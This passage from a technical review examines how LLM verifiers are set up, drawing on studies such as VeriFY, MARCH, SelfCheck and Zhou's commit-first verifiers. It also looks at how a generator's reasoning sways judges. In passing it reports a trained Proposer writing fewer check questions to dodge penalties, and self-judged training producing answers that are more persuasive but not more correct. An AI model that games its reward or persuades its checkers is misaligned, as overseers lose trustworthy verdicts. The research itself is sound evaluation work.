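| ChatGPT | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

ChatGPT's criticism reduced the number of hallucinations when ChatGPT counted them but slightly increased it when GPT-4 did. GPT-4's criticism halved the number when GPT-4 counted but barely reduced it when ChatGPT did. It seems that revision largely removed whatever the critic had flagged, so a second call to the same model found less to flag. Each call had a fresh context, but both applied the same model's standard for what counts as a hallucination. The paper's averages for ChatGPT and GPT-4 combine results from both critics and both counters to reduce this effect.

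### VeriFY: blind answers in the training data

To avoid making several calls for every answer, two projects from 2026 use blind checks to train a model instead. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriFY, which teaches a model to check its answers to trivia questions and to decline to answer when the check fails.

Each training example begins with the model's first answer. A stronger model reads that answer and writes a check question, often by rephrasing the original. The model being trained answers the check question without seeing its first answer, then answers the original question again with the check question and its answer in view. A judge compares the first and last answers, and the example ends with an answer if they agree or a refusal if they don't. Altinisik and colleagues keep only examples in which this consistency check correctly indicated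 whether the model's answer was true.

They then join all these stages into one continuous text and train the model to write such texts. When the trained model answers a question, its first answer is therefore in the context while it writes the check answer, as in the joint variant of Chain-of-Verification. The check answers in the training examples were written without the first answer in context, so at best the model has learned to write the kind of check answer it would have given without seeing the first one.

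To avoid teaching false statements, the training can leave out of its objective any stage that contains a wrong answer, while the model still reads it as context. In one version (span masking) it leaves out everything up to the last wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, trained in this way gave these results on the TriviaQA benchmark, as percentages of all questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Needless refusals | Justified refusals |
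|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 for both kinds | – |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 15.4 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 74.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 10.2 |
| VeriFY with span masking | 74.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 10.8 |

Knowledge probing trains the model to refuse questions that it previously got wrong. If a refusal counts as a flag, VeriFY has a detection rate of about 52% and a false-alarm rate of 6%, compared with 69% and 17% for knowledge probing. The d-prime values are 1.6 for VeriFY and 1.4 for knowledge probing, and the criteria are 0.77 and 0.22. VeriFY seems to discriminate a little better on this model, but the larger difference is that it refuses less readily. VeriFY is barely ahead of sampling several answers and refusing when they disagree.

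The experiments vary the masking, the kind of check question and the model that produced the training texts, but no version lets the check answer depend on the first answer. The closest comparison is a test without VeriFY's training, in which an unrelated question and answer comes before the real question, with or without the model's draft answer. For a 2-billion-parameter model, including the draft lowered precision from 94.3% to 79.9% and raised recall from 56.4% to 69.8%. For the 9-billion-parameter model, including it raised both. The test provides little evidence about blinding, because the unrelated question didn't check anything and the effect on precision differed between the models.

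### MARCH: a blind checker that shares the reward

MARCH (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), developed mostly at Alibaba, trains a model to answer from supplied documents. The same model plays three roles. The Solver writes a response. The Proposer reads the response and writes a question for each important number in it. The Checker answers those questions from the documents. Its prompt contains only instructions, documents and questions, so it sees neither the Solver's response nor the numbers extracted from it. It answers all the questions in one call, as in the two-step variant, and the system takes a majority vote over several attempts.

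The reward is 0 if every number matches and −1 otherwise. Training uses this same reward to adjust the model on both the Solver's and the Checker's text. Blinding therefore also prevents the Checker from earning the full reward by copying the Solver's numbers. A blind Checker can increase agreement only by reading the documents as the Solver does, which can include misreading them in the same way.

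Questions can still pass on the draft's mistakes. In one example from Li and colleagues, the Solver writes that hallucinations affect 52–59% of patients with a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe. The Proposer asks for the lower and then the upper end of the range. The Checker finds 52% in a document about one group of patients and 59% in a document about another, and returns both. Both figures match the draft, even though they are separate rates rather than the ends of a range. The questions presupposed a range, so the blind Checker was never prompted to test whether one existed.

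The Proposer also wrote fewer questions as training went on, since a response with fewer checked numbers has fewer chances of a mismatch. Telling it to write at least three questions largely stopped the decline.

Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on two sets of tests for unsupported statements from 55.2% to about 75%. With one of the two training sets, its score on FACTS Grounding, which measures whether answers stick to a document, rose from 57.1% to 85.2%. These figures are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the version of each model that did best on the same benchmarks. The model also got better at judging pairs of responses that it could see in full, going from 29.7% to about 52%, so the improvement wasn't limited to blind checking.

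Training the Checker as well as the Solver clearly contributed to the gains. With one training set, average accuracy on questions that combine several documents was 19.3% before training, 29.2% after training only the Solver and 35.7% after training both. Other experiments change the reward or the starting model, but none gives the Checker the Solver's response. MARCH therefore shows that a system with a blind checker can work well, but not how much worse it would do if the checker saw the response.

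### Showing the answers to a blind observer

The most direct test of hiding the answer is in *Verification Mirage* (2026), which describes a pipeline for questions about medical images. The pipeline compares a model's original answer with a rival answer. One call, the observer, describes the relevant part of the image but is given neither answer. A later call decides which answer the description supports, without being told which one was the original.

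The experiment kept the original answers, the rival answers and the earlier decisions fixed, and changed only the information given to these calls. The figures are averages over six models on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images.

| | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both calls blind | 54.9% | 52.8% |
| Observer sees both answers | 53.6% | 55.8% |
| Later call knows which answer was the original | 54.2% | 53.9% |

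Showing the answers to the observer lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Revealing which answer was the original lowered it by 0.8 points, even though the image description stayed the same. For comparison, two runs of the unchanged pipeline differed by 0.3 points. The effects are small, but the altered calls were used in only 361 cases and all other decisions stayed the same, so the averages understate the effect in the cases where visibility could matter. The measures of bias also got worse, which suggests that some of the change was in strictness.

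## Verifiers that solve the problem before reading the candidate answer

When a problem has a single right answer, a verifier can solve it and compare the result with the candidate answer, so it doesn't need check questions drawn from the candidate. If the verifier settles on its own answer before reading the candidate, the candidate can't influence that answer.

### Copied arithmetic

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4 sometimes endorsed wrong answers to problems it could solve. One problem was to find the total cost of five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. As the verifier, GPT-4 received two candidate totals, $115 and $295. It calculated the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and judged the second candidate correct. When it received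 only the question, it gave the correct total, $280.

The researchers compared three prompts on ten maths questions. Each question came with answers from two weaker models, shown in both orders, for a total of 20 cases. A failure means GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

| Prompt | Where the verifier solves the problem | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No instruction to solve it | 14 of 20 |
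| Chain-of-thought | In the same call, with both answers in view | 6 of 20 |
| Reference-guided | In a separate call without the answers; a later call sees the solution and both answers | 3 of 20 |

Telling the verifier to solve the problem first more than halved the failures, but it didn't guarantee an independent solution. One question asked how many integers satisfy |*x* + 5| < 10. The answer is 19 (the integers from −14 to 4). One candidate found the right range but counted 20. GPT-4 was told to solve the problem independently, but it reproduced that candidate's working almost word for word, including the miscount, and then rejected the other candidate's correct answer. When it solved the problem in a separate call, it got 19.

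The test is too small to show how much the separate call adds. The difference between six failures and three could easily be chance, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often each prompt led GPT-4 to reject a correct answer, so part of the improvement may come from GPT-4 rejecting more answers overall, right or wrong. Some verifiers continued to solve the problem and judge the answers in the same call. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for language-model verifiers, includes one that is prompted to write its own reference answer before analysing the two responses.

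### SelfCheck: regenerating one step at a time

Comparing a candidate answer with a second full solution can show that the two answers differ, but not where the solutions diverge. *SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) applies this comparison to each step of a solution. It makes four separate calls per step, and no call includes the conversation from the previous one.

1. Extract the target. The call receives the question, the earlier steps and the step under review. It describes in one sentence what the step does.
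2. Collect the information. The call receives the same material, with the sentences of the question numbered, and names the facts and earlier steps that the step relies on.
3. Regenerate. The call receives the target and the selected information, but not the original step, and works the step out afresh.
4. Compare. The call receives both versions and decides whether the new one supports, contradicts or is not directly related to the original conclusion.

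Suppose a solution to the bookstore problem computes the three subtotals in its first three steps and ends with "100 + 90 + 90 = 295". For the last step, the target might be "add up the cost of the three kinds of book", and the selected information would be the three subtotals. The regenerating call gets $280. The comparing call compares this with $295 and reports a contradiction. The first three steps match their regenerated versions, so the check also shows that the mistake is in the addition.

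The verdicts combine into a confidence score for the whole solution:

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + e^{k}}, \qquad k = n_{\text{contradicts}} + 0.3\, n_{\text{not related}}.$$

A solution with no failed checks scores 1. The bookstore solution, with one contradiction, scores 0.54, and a second contradiction would lower its score to 0.24. Miao and colleagues use the scores to choose an answer by weighted vote among several solutions to the same question.

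The target description can pass the mistake on to the regenerating call, much as a yes/no check question can. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) discusses a problem in which two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. In one wrong solution, the price of the pair is 80% of $10, or $8, instead of $16. If SelfCheck's first call described the target as "find the discounted price of the pair", the regenerating call would have a fair chance of getting $16. If the target were "take 80% of $10", the call would get $8 again, and the two versions would match. The prompt asks for a brief sentence that doesn't copy the step, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

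Zhang and colleagues instead trained a verifier to write an "expected answer" for each step while it could see the solution. In this example, the verifier wrote $16 and rejected the solution. One selected example can't show how often this works, but it suggests that a verifier doesn't always copy a solution it can see.

Miao and colleagues tested simpler versions of SelfCheck to see which parts mattered, using GPT-3.5 on 100 multiple-choice maths questions. They measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

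| Method | What the checking call receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution at once | The question and every step | 55.0% |
| One step, one call | The question, all earlier steps and the step | 57.2% |
| Direct error check | Selected information and the step | 63.1% |
| Direct error check with a worked example | The same, plus the example | 64.2% |
| SelfCheck | Selected information and the target; the step appears only in the comparison | 66.7% |

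Selecting the information added about six points, although the wording of the prompt also changed. Regenerating the step without seeing it added 3.6 points, or 2.5 compared with the version that had a worked example. These gains are modest, and the comparison used 100 questions and reported no margins of error. No version regenerated the step with the original in view, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of hiding the step from the benefit of regenerating it.

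The effect on final answers varied. With two solutions per question, weighted voting beat majority voting by 5.4 points on that benchmark when GPT-3.5 both solved and checked. When GPT-4 did both on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 86.9%. Checking could improve little, because only 8.2% of the questions had one correct and one incorrect solution. Using GPT-3.5 to check the same GPT-4 solutions raised accuracy by one point. Miao and colleagues suggest that two different models make less similar errors. But on harder competition problems, GPT-4 was the better checker, raising accuracy by 3.4 points compared with 1.0 for GPT-3.5.

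### Showing a step with only its premises

*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested the selection of information more directly. ChatGPT numbered every fact in the question and every step of its solution, and cited in each step the numbers it relied on. A checking call then received one step and the text of the premises that step cited, without the rest of the argument. The call still included the step's conclusion, so the verifier could still anchor on it.

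The test used six sets of problems, each with 50 valid and 50 faulty solutions. The last two columns are calculated from the average rates.

| What the checking call receives | Valid solutions accepted | Faulty solutions caught | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole solution | 97% | 7% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| One step and all premises | 66% | 48% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| One step and its cited premises | 85% | 54% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
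| The same, without a worked example | 75% | 31% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Splitting the solution into steps made the check much stricter but no better at telling valid solutions from faulty ones. Removing the premises that a step didn't cite roughly tripled d-prime, and the check became somewhat more lenient. This is good evidence that a smaller context can improve discrimination, although Ling and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer distractions, not to less anchoring. The gain also depended on having a worked example of a check in the prompt. Without one, the same reduced set of premises gave a d-prime close to zero.

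The benefit disappeared on a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, where the check caught only 6% of the faulty solutions. Ling and colleagues suspect this is because each step in this task depends on all the previous ones.

Using the checks to discard solutions slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers. In one problem, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. ChatGPT correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but cited only the fact about April, so the check rejected the step, as the rules justified, and removed a correct answer.

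A check that sees only the premises a step cites can also miss a misreading of the question. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and her parents give her more pennies. Asked how many pennies she has now, ChatGPT converted the quarters into cents and started from 267 instead of 17. The check accepted this. Ling and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguous word "pennies", but the step cited only the first fact, so the checking call also lacked the later sentences that make it clear the question is about coins.

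*Solver Agent* (2026) describes a physics system that uses the same separation. Its step verifier receives one entry from the solver's record and the full text of the entries listed as its dependencies, "and nothing else". The verifier has its own computing tools, so it can rederive a result without relying on the original calculation. The solver decides which steps are important enough to check. This saves calls, but an error in a step the solver considers routine may get past this stage. A second verifier later reviews the whole record.

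### Making the verifier commit

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer school maths problems, judge its own answers, and train on the verdicts. The answers became more persuasive but not more accurate. After training, the judge passed 94% of them, though only about 20% were right.

Zhou then tested the same model on the wrong answers from this process. The second and third rows come from a sample of 128 questions and the others from the full set of 1,319.

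| What the verifier does | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Scores the candidate | 90.6% |
| Scores it after an instruction to solve the problem first | 71.9% |
| Writes "My answer: ..." first, with the candidate in view | 1.2% |
| Solves the problem without the candidate | 1.0% |

In the last two rows, the verifier accepts a candidate only if it matches the verifier's own answer. The verifier that solved the problem without seeing the candidate still accepted 97% of the correct answers, so greater strictness alone doesn't explain the improvement. D-prime rises from about 0.5 in the first row to 4.2 in the last. Switching models without changing the procedure helped much less. Larger and unrelated models that only scored the candidates still accepted 57% to 92% of the wrong answers.

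Zhou concludes that it matters whether the verifier commits to an answer, not whether it can see the candidate. That may be true of this model on easy problems, but the two prompts also differ in another way. The basic prompt asks for a reply in a fixed format that begins with the score, and Zhou describes adding the instruction to solve first to that prompt. If the format stayed the same, the verifier under the basic prompt could not write out a solution before giving its score. The commit-first prompt may therefore have helped mostly by getting the model to do the calculation at all. However, Zheng and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt did leave room for working, and GPT-4 still copied a candidate's miscount.

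Zhou also gives a useful limit on how often this kind of verifier can accept a wrong answer. If its own answer doesn't depend on the candidate, it can match a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake, so

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{candidate wrong}) \le 1 - s,$$

where *s* is how often the verifier solves those problems correctly. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems by itself, which puts the limit at about 7%. Accepting 71.9% is far above that, so this verifier either let the candidate influence its answer or never really solved the problem.

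### When the verifier's own answer is wrong

The limit above covers only missed errors, but a verifier that requires a match also rejects a correct candidate whenever its own answer is wrong. Suppose it solves 80% of the problems the generator got right but only 40% of those the generator got wrong, since they tend to be harder. Suppose also that half of its wrong answers in the second group match the generator's. It then rejects 20% of the correct candidates and accepts 30% of the wrong ones (60% × 50%), even though it never copied the generator's answers.

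Zhou's main experiment largely avoids this problem by weakening the generator, which had to answer with its reasoning suppressed. The generator got about 20% right, while the same model got 93% right when it solved the problems as a verifier. A developer with such a verifier would do better to use its answers directly. When the verifier is no better than the generator, agreement between them still justifies more confidence, but, as in Chain-of-Verification, a mismatch doesn't show which is wrong.

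Zhou tested weaker verifiers on programming problems. A model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a verifier selected among them. Zhou measured how far the verifier's pass rate for the selected programs exceeded their real pass rate on hidden tests. Requiring an 8-billion-parameter verifier to commit to its own solution first reduced this excess from 38 to 23 points. The same requirement raised the excess from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which mostly got its own solutions wrong. The drop for the larger model does not by itself prove that it got better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, because a stricter verifier would also reduce the excess.

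Solving first can also waste the advantage of having a candidate answer to check. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 is right takes only one multiplication. Checking individual steps preserves this advantage. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a verifier can check how step 2 follows from step 1 without knowing the final answer. An error that comes from a generator's confident false belief is harder to catch, because there may be no faulty step to find.

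A verifier that can replace the answer poses a similar risk. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) warns that a verifier that just writes another fluent solution can change a correct answer to a wrong one. The paper recommends measuring whether the verifier finds a concrete inconsistency and whether it leaves the answer alone when it finds none.

Even for maths, comparing two answers can require judgment. *AutoVerifier* (2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in an exact calculation but may both be acceptable in an applied one. For open-ended work, there may be no single answer to match. Two correct patches for the customer export could share hardly a line of code, and a verifier that had written one might reject the other merely for being different. Running both patches on the same test accounts would be a better comparison. Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research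 and suggests that the verifier could commit to criteria or executable tests instead of an answer.

Each check also takes at least as much compute as another attempt at the problem. In one set of Zhou's experiments, the verifier that solved the problem itself could write up to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), while the one that only scored the candidate could write up to 256. The extra room to reason may account for some of the first verifier's advantage. SelfCheck needs about 40 calls for a ten-step solution. The same compute could instead generate more solutions for a majority vote, but on the 100 questions Miao and colleagues used for their comparisons, voting stopped improving at nine solutions and never reached the accuracy SelfCheck had with fewer.

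## Showing or hiding the generator's reasoning

Many verifiers read a question and an answer and give a verdict without first solving the problem. The developer has to decide whether to show them the reasoning behind the answer too. An expert might use that reasoning to spot a guess or a misremembered fact, but it might make a wrong answer more convincing to a reader who knows less. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested how language models respond to such reasoning in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*.

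### The same answers, judged twice

The generator wrote out its reasoning and a final answer for 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions covers single facts, HotpotQA covers facts that take several steps to find, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MATH500 contains competition maths problems. Ten models then judged every answer twice, once with only the question and answer and once with the reasoning too. A separate model had already labelled the answers right or wrong by comparing them with a reference.

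The verifier had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, without first writing out any reasoning of its own. A flag in this experiment therefore means only that the verifier wasn't sure the answer was correct.

On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 23.2% of the questions correctly. When it judged these answers without seeing the reasoning behind them, it accepted 57.8%. With the reasoning, it accepted 88.0%, and the share of its verdicts that were right fell from 58.2% to 33.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer of the answers when it saw the reasoning, 18.8% compared with 43.0% without it, and the share of its verdicts that were right rose from 75.8% to 84.0%.

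When asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video was, the generator produced reasoning that put the song on the wrong album, speculated that the girl was a fan, and ended with the wrong name. The album error gives a verifier reason to distrust the rest if it can detect the error; otherwise, the reasoning appears coherent. When asked when Toyota first came to the United States, the generator answered 1958, but its reasoning mentioned that some sources give 1957, which was the reference answer. A verifier shown only "1958" would have no indication of that doubt.

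Tu and colleagues conclude that the generator's reasoning easily sways weak verifiers, while strong ones can sometimes use it as evidence. They count Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong because the models are large and themselves score well on these questions.

### Stricter, but no better at telling right from wrong

The paper reports accepted wrong answers and rejected right answers as shares of all answers. Dividing these by the 76.8% of answers that were wrong and the 23.2% that were right, respectively, lets us calculate detection and false-alarm rates. Those rates then give d-prime (discrimination) and the criterion (lower for a stricter verifier). These four measures are in the last four columns below; they are not in the paper and have no confidence intervals. Each cell gives the figure without the reasoning and then with it.

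| Verifier | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 1.0 → 0.65 | 0.5 → 1.4 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4% → 52.8% | 81% → 43% | 25% → 15% | 1.5 → 0.9 | −0.1 → 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% | 1.7 → 1.5 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 1.5 → 1.4 | 0.6 → 0.0 |
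| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 1.9 → 1.6 | 0.4 → −0.6 |

With the reasoning in view, Claude caught 81 more wrong answers but also rejected 40 more right ones. Its overall agreement rose because there were 384 wrong answers and only 116 right ones. At the same rates, showing the reasoning would raise Claude's agreement only if more than about 62% of the answers were wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, agreement would have fallen from 81% to 74%.

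So the gain seems to come from strictness. If the bell-curve model holds, an answer-only Claude that rejected 44% of the right answers would have caught about 96% of the wrong ones, slightly more than it caught with the reasoning. D-prime fell for all ten verifiers on this dataset. Any single fall is weak evidence, since there were only 116 right answers, and the ten results aren't independent because every verifier judged the same answers. But nothing here suggests that the reasoning helped any verifier tell right answers from wrong ones better.

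The extra strictness might still be worth having. Claude accepted 215 answers when it didn't see the generator's reasoning, and 49% of them were right. When it saw the reasoning, it accepted 94, and 69% were right.

Some of Claude's new false alarms may also be reasonable. The verifier was asked whether it was sure, so "uncertain" is a fair reply when the reasoning shows that the generator guessed and happened to be right. That reply still counts as an error in the experiment.

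The maths datasets show how much the mix of answers matters. On GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B got 94% right, showing it the reasoning raised its agreement as a verifier from 75.2% to 94.6%. It did so by accepting 99% of the answers, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12. Tu and colleagues therefore also made a balanced set from MATH500, with 70 right and 70 wrong answers. These are the counts implied by the paper's percentages:

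| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted, of 70 | Right answers rejected, of 70 | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37 → 59 | 8 → 0 | 67.9% → 57.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 → 61 | 4 → 0 | 80.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 → 49 | 14 → 2 | 52.9% → 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58 → 61 | 0 → 0 | 58.6% → 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | 1 → 6 | 5 → 8 | 95.7% → 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 → 38 | 2 → 15 | 63.6% → 62.1% |

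Claude again became stricter, and with a balanced mix the gain in agreement disappeared. (For the full MATH500 set, the paper's table shows Claude's agreement rising from 77.8% to 89.4%, but the error rates in the same row imply a fall from 89.4% to 77.8%.) Only Llama-3.1-8B, among the weakest models in the study, clearly improved. The difference between weak and strong verifiers is therefore less clear on maths than on trivia.

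Seeing the generator's reasoning did help some verifiers accept right answers to easy maths problems. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the GSM8K answers, Claude rejected 204 of the 478 right ones without the reasoning and 56 with it. However, it also accepted six of the 22 wrong answers with the reasoning, compared with three without it. Claude had to answer in one word and couldn't write out a calculation, so the generator's working supplied one. A verifier with room to do its own arithmetic would presumably benefit less.

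Tu and colleagues also had three Qwen models judge their own answers in the same output that produced them. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers this way. It accepted 61.7% in a separate call that included the reasoning and 53.7% in a separate call without it. For this model, using a separate call barely changed the acceptance rate when the reasoning was included.

### Reasoning from a stronger generator

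The results for Claude and DeepSeek-V3.1 above depend partly on which generator wrote the answers. The next table gives agreement with the ground truth on Natural Questions, again first without the reasoning and then with it.

| Generator | Its answers that were right | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | 75.8% → 84.0% | 63.4% → 76.2% | 74.0% → 74.0% |
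| Qwen3-14B | 31.2% | 77.2% → 77.2% | 62.8% → 61.8% | 73.6% → 70.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 73.0% → 70.4% | 64.0% → 67.4% | 74.6% → 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 90.0% → 55.8% | 80.4% → 49.0% | 88.0% → 51.6% |

Claude's eight-point gain did not recur with either of the larger Qwen generators. When shown only the answers, Claude rejected 9% of Qwen3-8B's right answers but 64% of Qwen3-14B's and 71% of Qwen3-32B's, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Claude's gain is therefore based on one run in which its answer-only verdicts happened to be lenient.

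The last row is much more worrying. When Claude was shown the reasoning, the share of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers it caught fell from 88% to 37%. It also rejected more of the right answers, so a change in strictness can't explain this. Its d-prime dropped from about 2.6 to 0.4. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when its answer is wrong, but they didn't test this directly.

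Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale, using 15 models as both generators and verifiers on 12 benchmarks of maths, knowledge and reasoning. Their verifiers wrote out their own reasoning before giving a verdict, which Tu and colleagues' verifiers could not do. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. To keep the comparison fair, they calculated detection rates only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once.

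Their explanation is that weak generators contradict themselves or make other errors on the surface of the text. A strong generator is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason correctly from the mistake, so every later step is consistent with it. A model that searched the solutions for surface errors did find fewer in those from stronger generators.

A better verifier didn't help much when the generator was strong. Filtering out rejected solutions then raised the share of correct answers by at most about ten percentage points, whether the verifier was GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Filtering helped more when the generator was weak. On one group of moderately easy problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered their solutions and by 2.5 points afterwards.

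Zhou and colleagues always showed the verifier the full solution, so their experiment can't separate the effect of convincing reasoning from the effect of more plausible final answers. The comparison of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers with and without the reasoning shown partly separates them, since the answers were the same in both conditions and detection collapsed only when the reasoning was visible. However, this comparison covers only one generator and one trivia dataset, and the verifiers had to give their verdicts without thinking first.

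### What irrelevant sentences do to the verdict

Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning to find out what in it affected the verdicts. These covered the time the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, the freezing and boiling points of water, the number of bones in the human body, and the largest ocean and tallest mountain. In other versions, they made some of these facts false, for example by saying that the Earth's year lasts 100 days. The questions again came from Natural Questions, but they were a different selection, and Qwen3-8B answered 44.8% of them correctly.

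| Verifier | Accepted with the original reasoning | True sentences at the start | True sentences at the end | Mostly false sentences at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

The paper presents this as evidence that verifiers respond to both fluency and factual accuracy. False sentences usually lowered acceptance more than true ones did, but adding more false sentences had no consistent effect. GPT-4o accepted more answers with the last version than with the true sentences.

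None of these sentences has any bearing on whether the answer is right, yet the verdicts depended partly on them. When the reasoning began with true facts about the Earth and water, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only five of 500 answers, although 224 were right, so it rejected at least 219 right answers. A person might also become suspicious of an explanation that opened with the boiling point of water, but a careful one would then check the answer, which these verifiers could not do.

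### When the reasoning is the work

The case for hiding the reasoning is strongest when the verifier can check the answer without it, as with a date or a name. To judge a proof, the verifier needs to see more than the last line, which is usually just the statement the user asked the generator to prove.

Some faults appear only in the steps, even when a problem has a short answer. Suppose a student has to find the largest number *C* such that *a*² + *b*² ≥ *Cab* for all positive *a* and *b*. The student tries *a* = *b* = 1, gets 2 ≥ *C*, and answers 2. The answer is right, but one pair of values can't show that the inequality holds for every other pair. The missing argument is that (*a* − *b*)² is never negative. A verifier given only the answer can't detect this fault. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) uses separate verifiers for this fault, logical gaps, improper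 rounding and wrong calculations, and a fifth that checks only the final answer.

Models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning often enough to matter. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) collects olympiad problems on which this happened. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' answers were right about 16 percentage points more often than their reasoning. The later paper's own results suggest that the gap shrinks for the largest and best models.

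Some of a generator's reasoning is part of the work being verified, and some only argues for that work. One way to tell them apart is to delete the reasoning and see whether the work changes. Deleting a proof's steps removes the proof, but the patch to the customer export behaves the same without the generator's note that an earlier step removes empty records. A developer can therefore withhold the note from the verifier without hiding any of the work. A single call can produce both kinds of reasoning, and some proof-writing systems give the verifier the finished proof but not the thinking that led to it.

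For a maths problem with a short answer, whether the verifier should judge the steps as well as the answer depends on what the user wants. Tu and colleagues point out that rejecting a correct answer because of a flawed step is a mistake if the task is to judge the answer. When marking homework, though, the verifier's main job is to catch such steps. The developer has to tell the verifier which task it is doing, and an evaluation has to score it accordingly.

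### Right answers hide broken steps

Showing the steps is only useful if the verifier checks them. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether models do so, using 1,001 maths solutions that had valid answers but broken reasoning. They removed a fact from the question, removed an essential step, shuffled the steps, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws.

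The models could solve the original problems at least 94.7% of the time. They also gave a grade below 3 to at least 97.4% of solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. They did far worse when the reasoning was wrong but the answer was right. OpenAI's o1 gave full marks to 74.8% of these solutions and GPT-5 to 48.4%. Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine models, gave full marks to 16.6%.

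In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap but gave full marks, on the assumption that the student must have done the subtraction "internally".

Many teachers would not deduct points for that. The 195 people who did the same grading task were also close to chance on missing steps, so the models may have failed partly because they applied a looser standard for what counts as a flaw. However, the instructions included an example in which shuffled steps earned only 1 point, and many models still accepted shuffled steps. Overall, the human graders caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions, compared with 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. They also marked down about 17% of the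 sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5%. The human graders saw only the easier problems, which gave them some advantage.

Sun and colleagues argue that the models often work out the answer, see that it matches, and then explain away anything odd in the steps. To test this, they took broken solutions that four open models had accepted and changed the final answer by one, leaving the steps alone. Between 50% and 87% of the verdicts changed to rejections. This shows that the models often reject a wrong answer even when they have accepted a missing step. It is weaker evidence that the right answer made them overlook the missing step, because the altered solutions contain a new and more obvious mistake, which is itself a good reason to reject them.

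Process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps, had much the same trouble. Three of them accepted most sound solutions and rejected most solutions with wrong answers, but none caught more than 67.8% of the flawed solutions that reached right answers.

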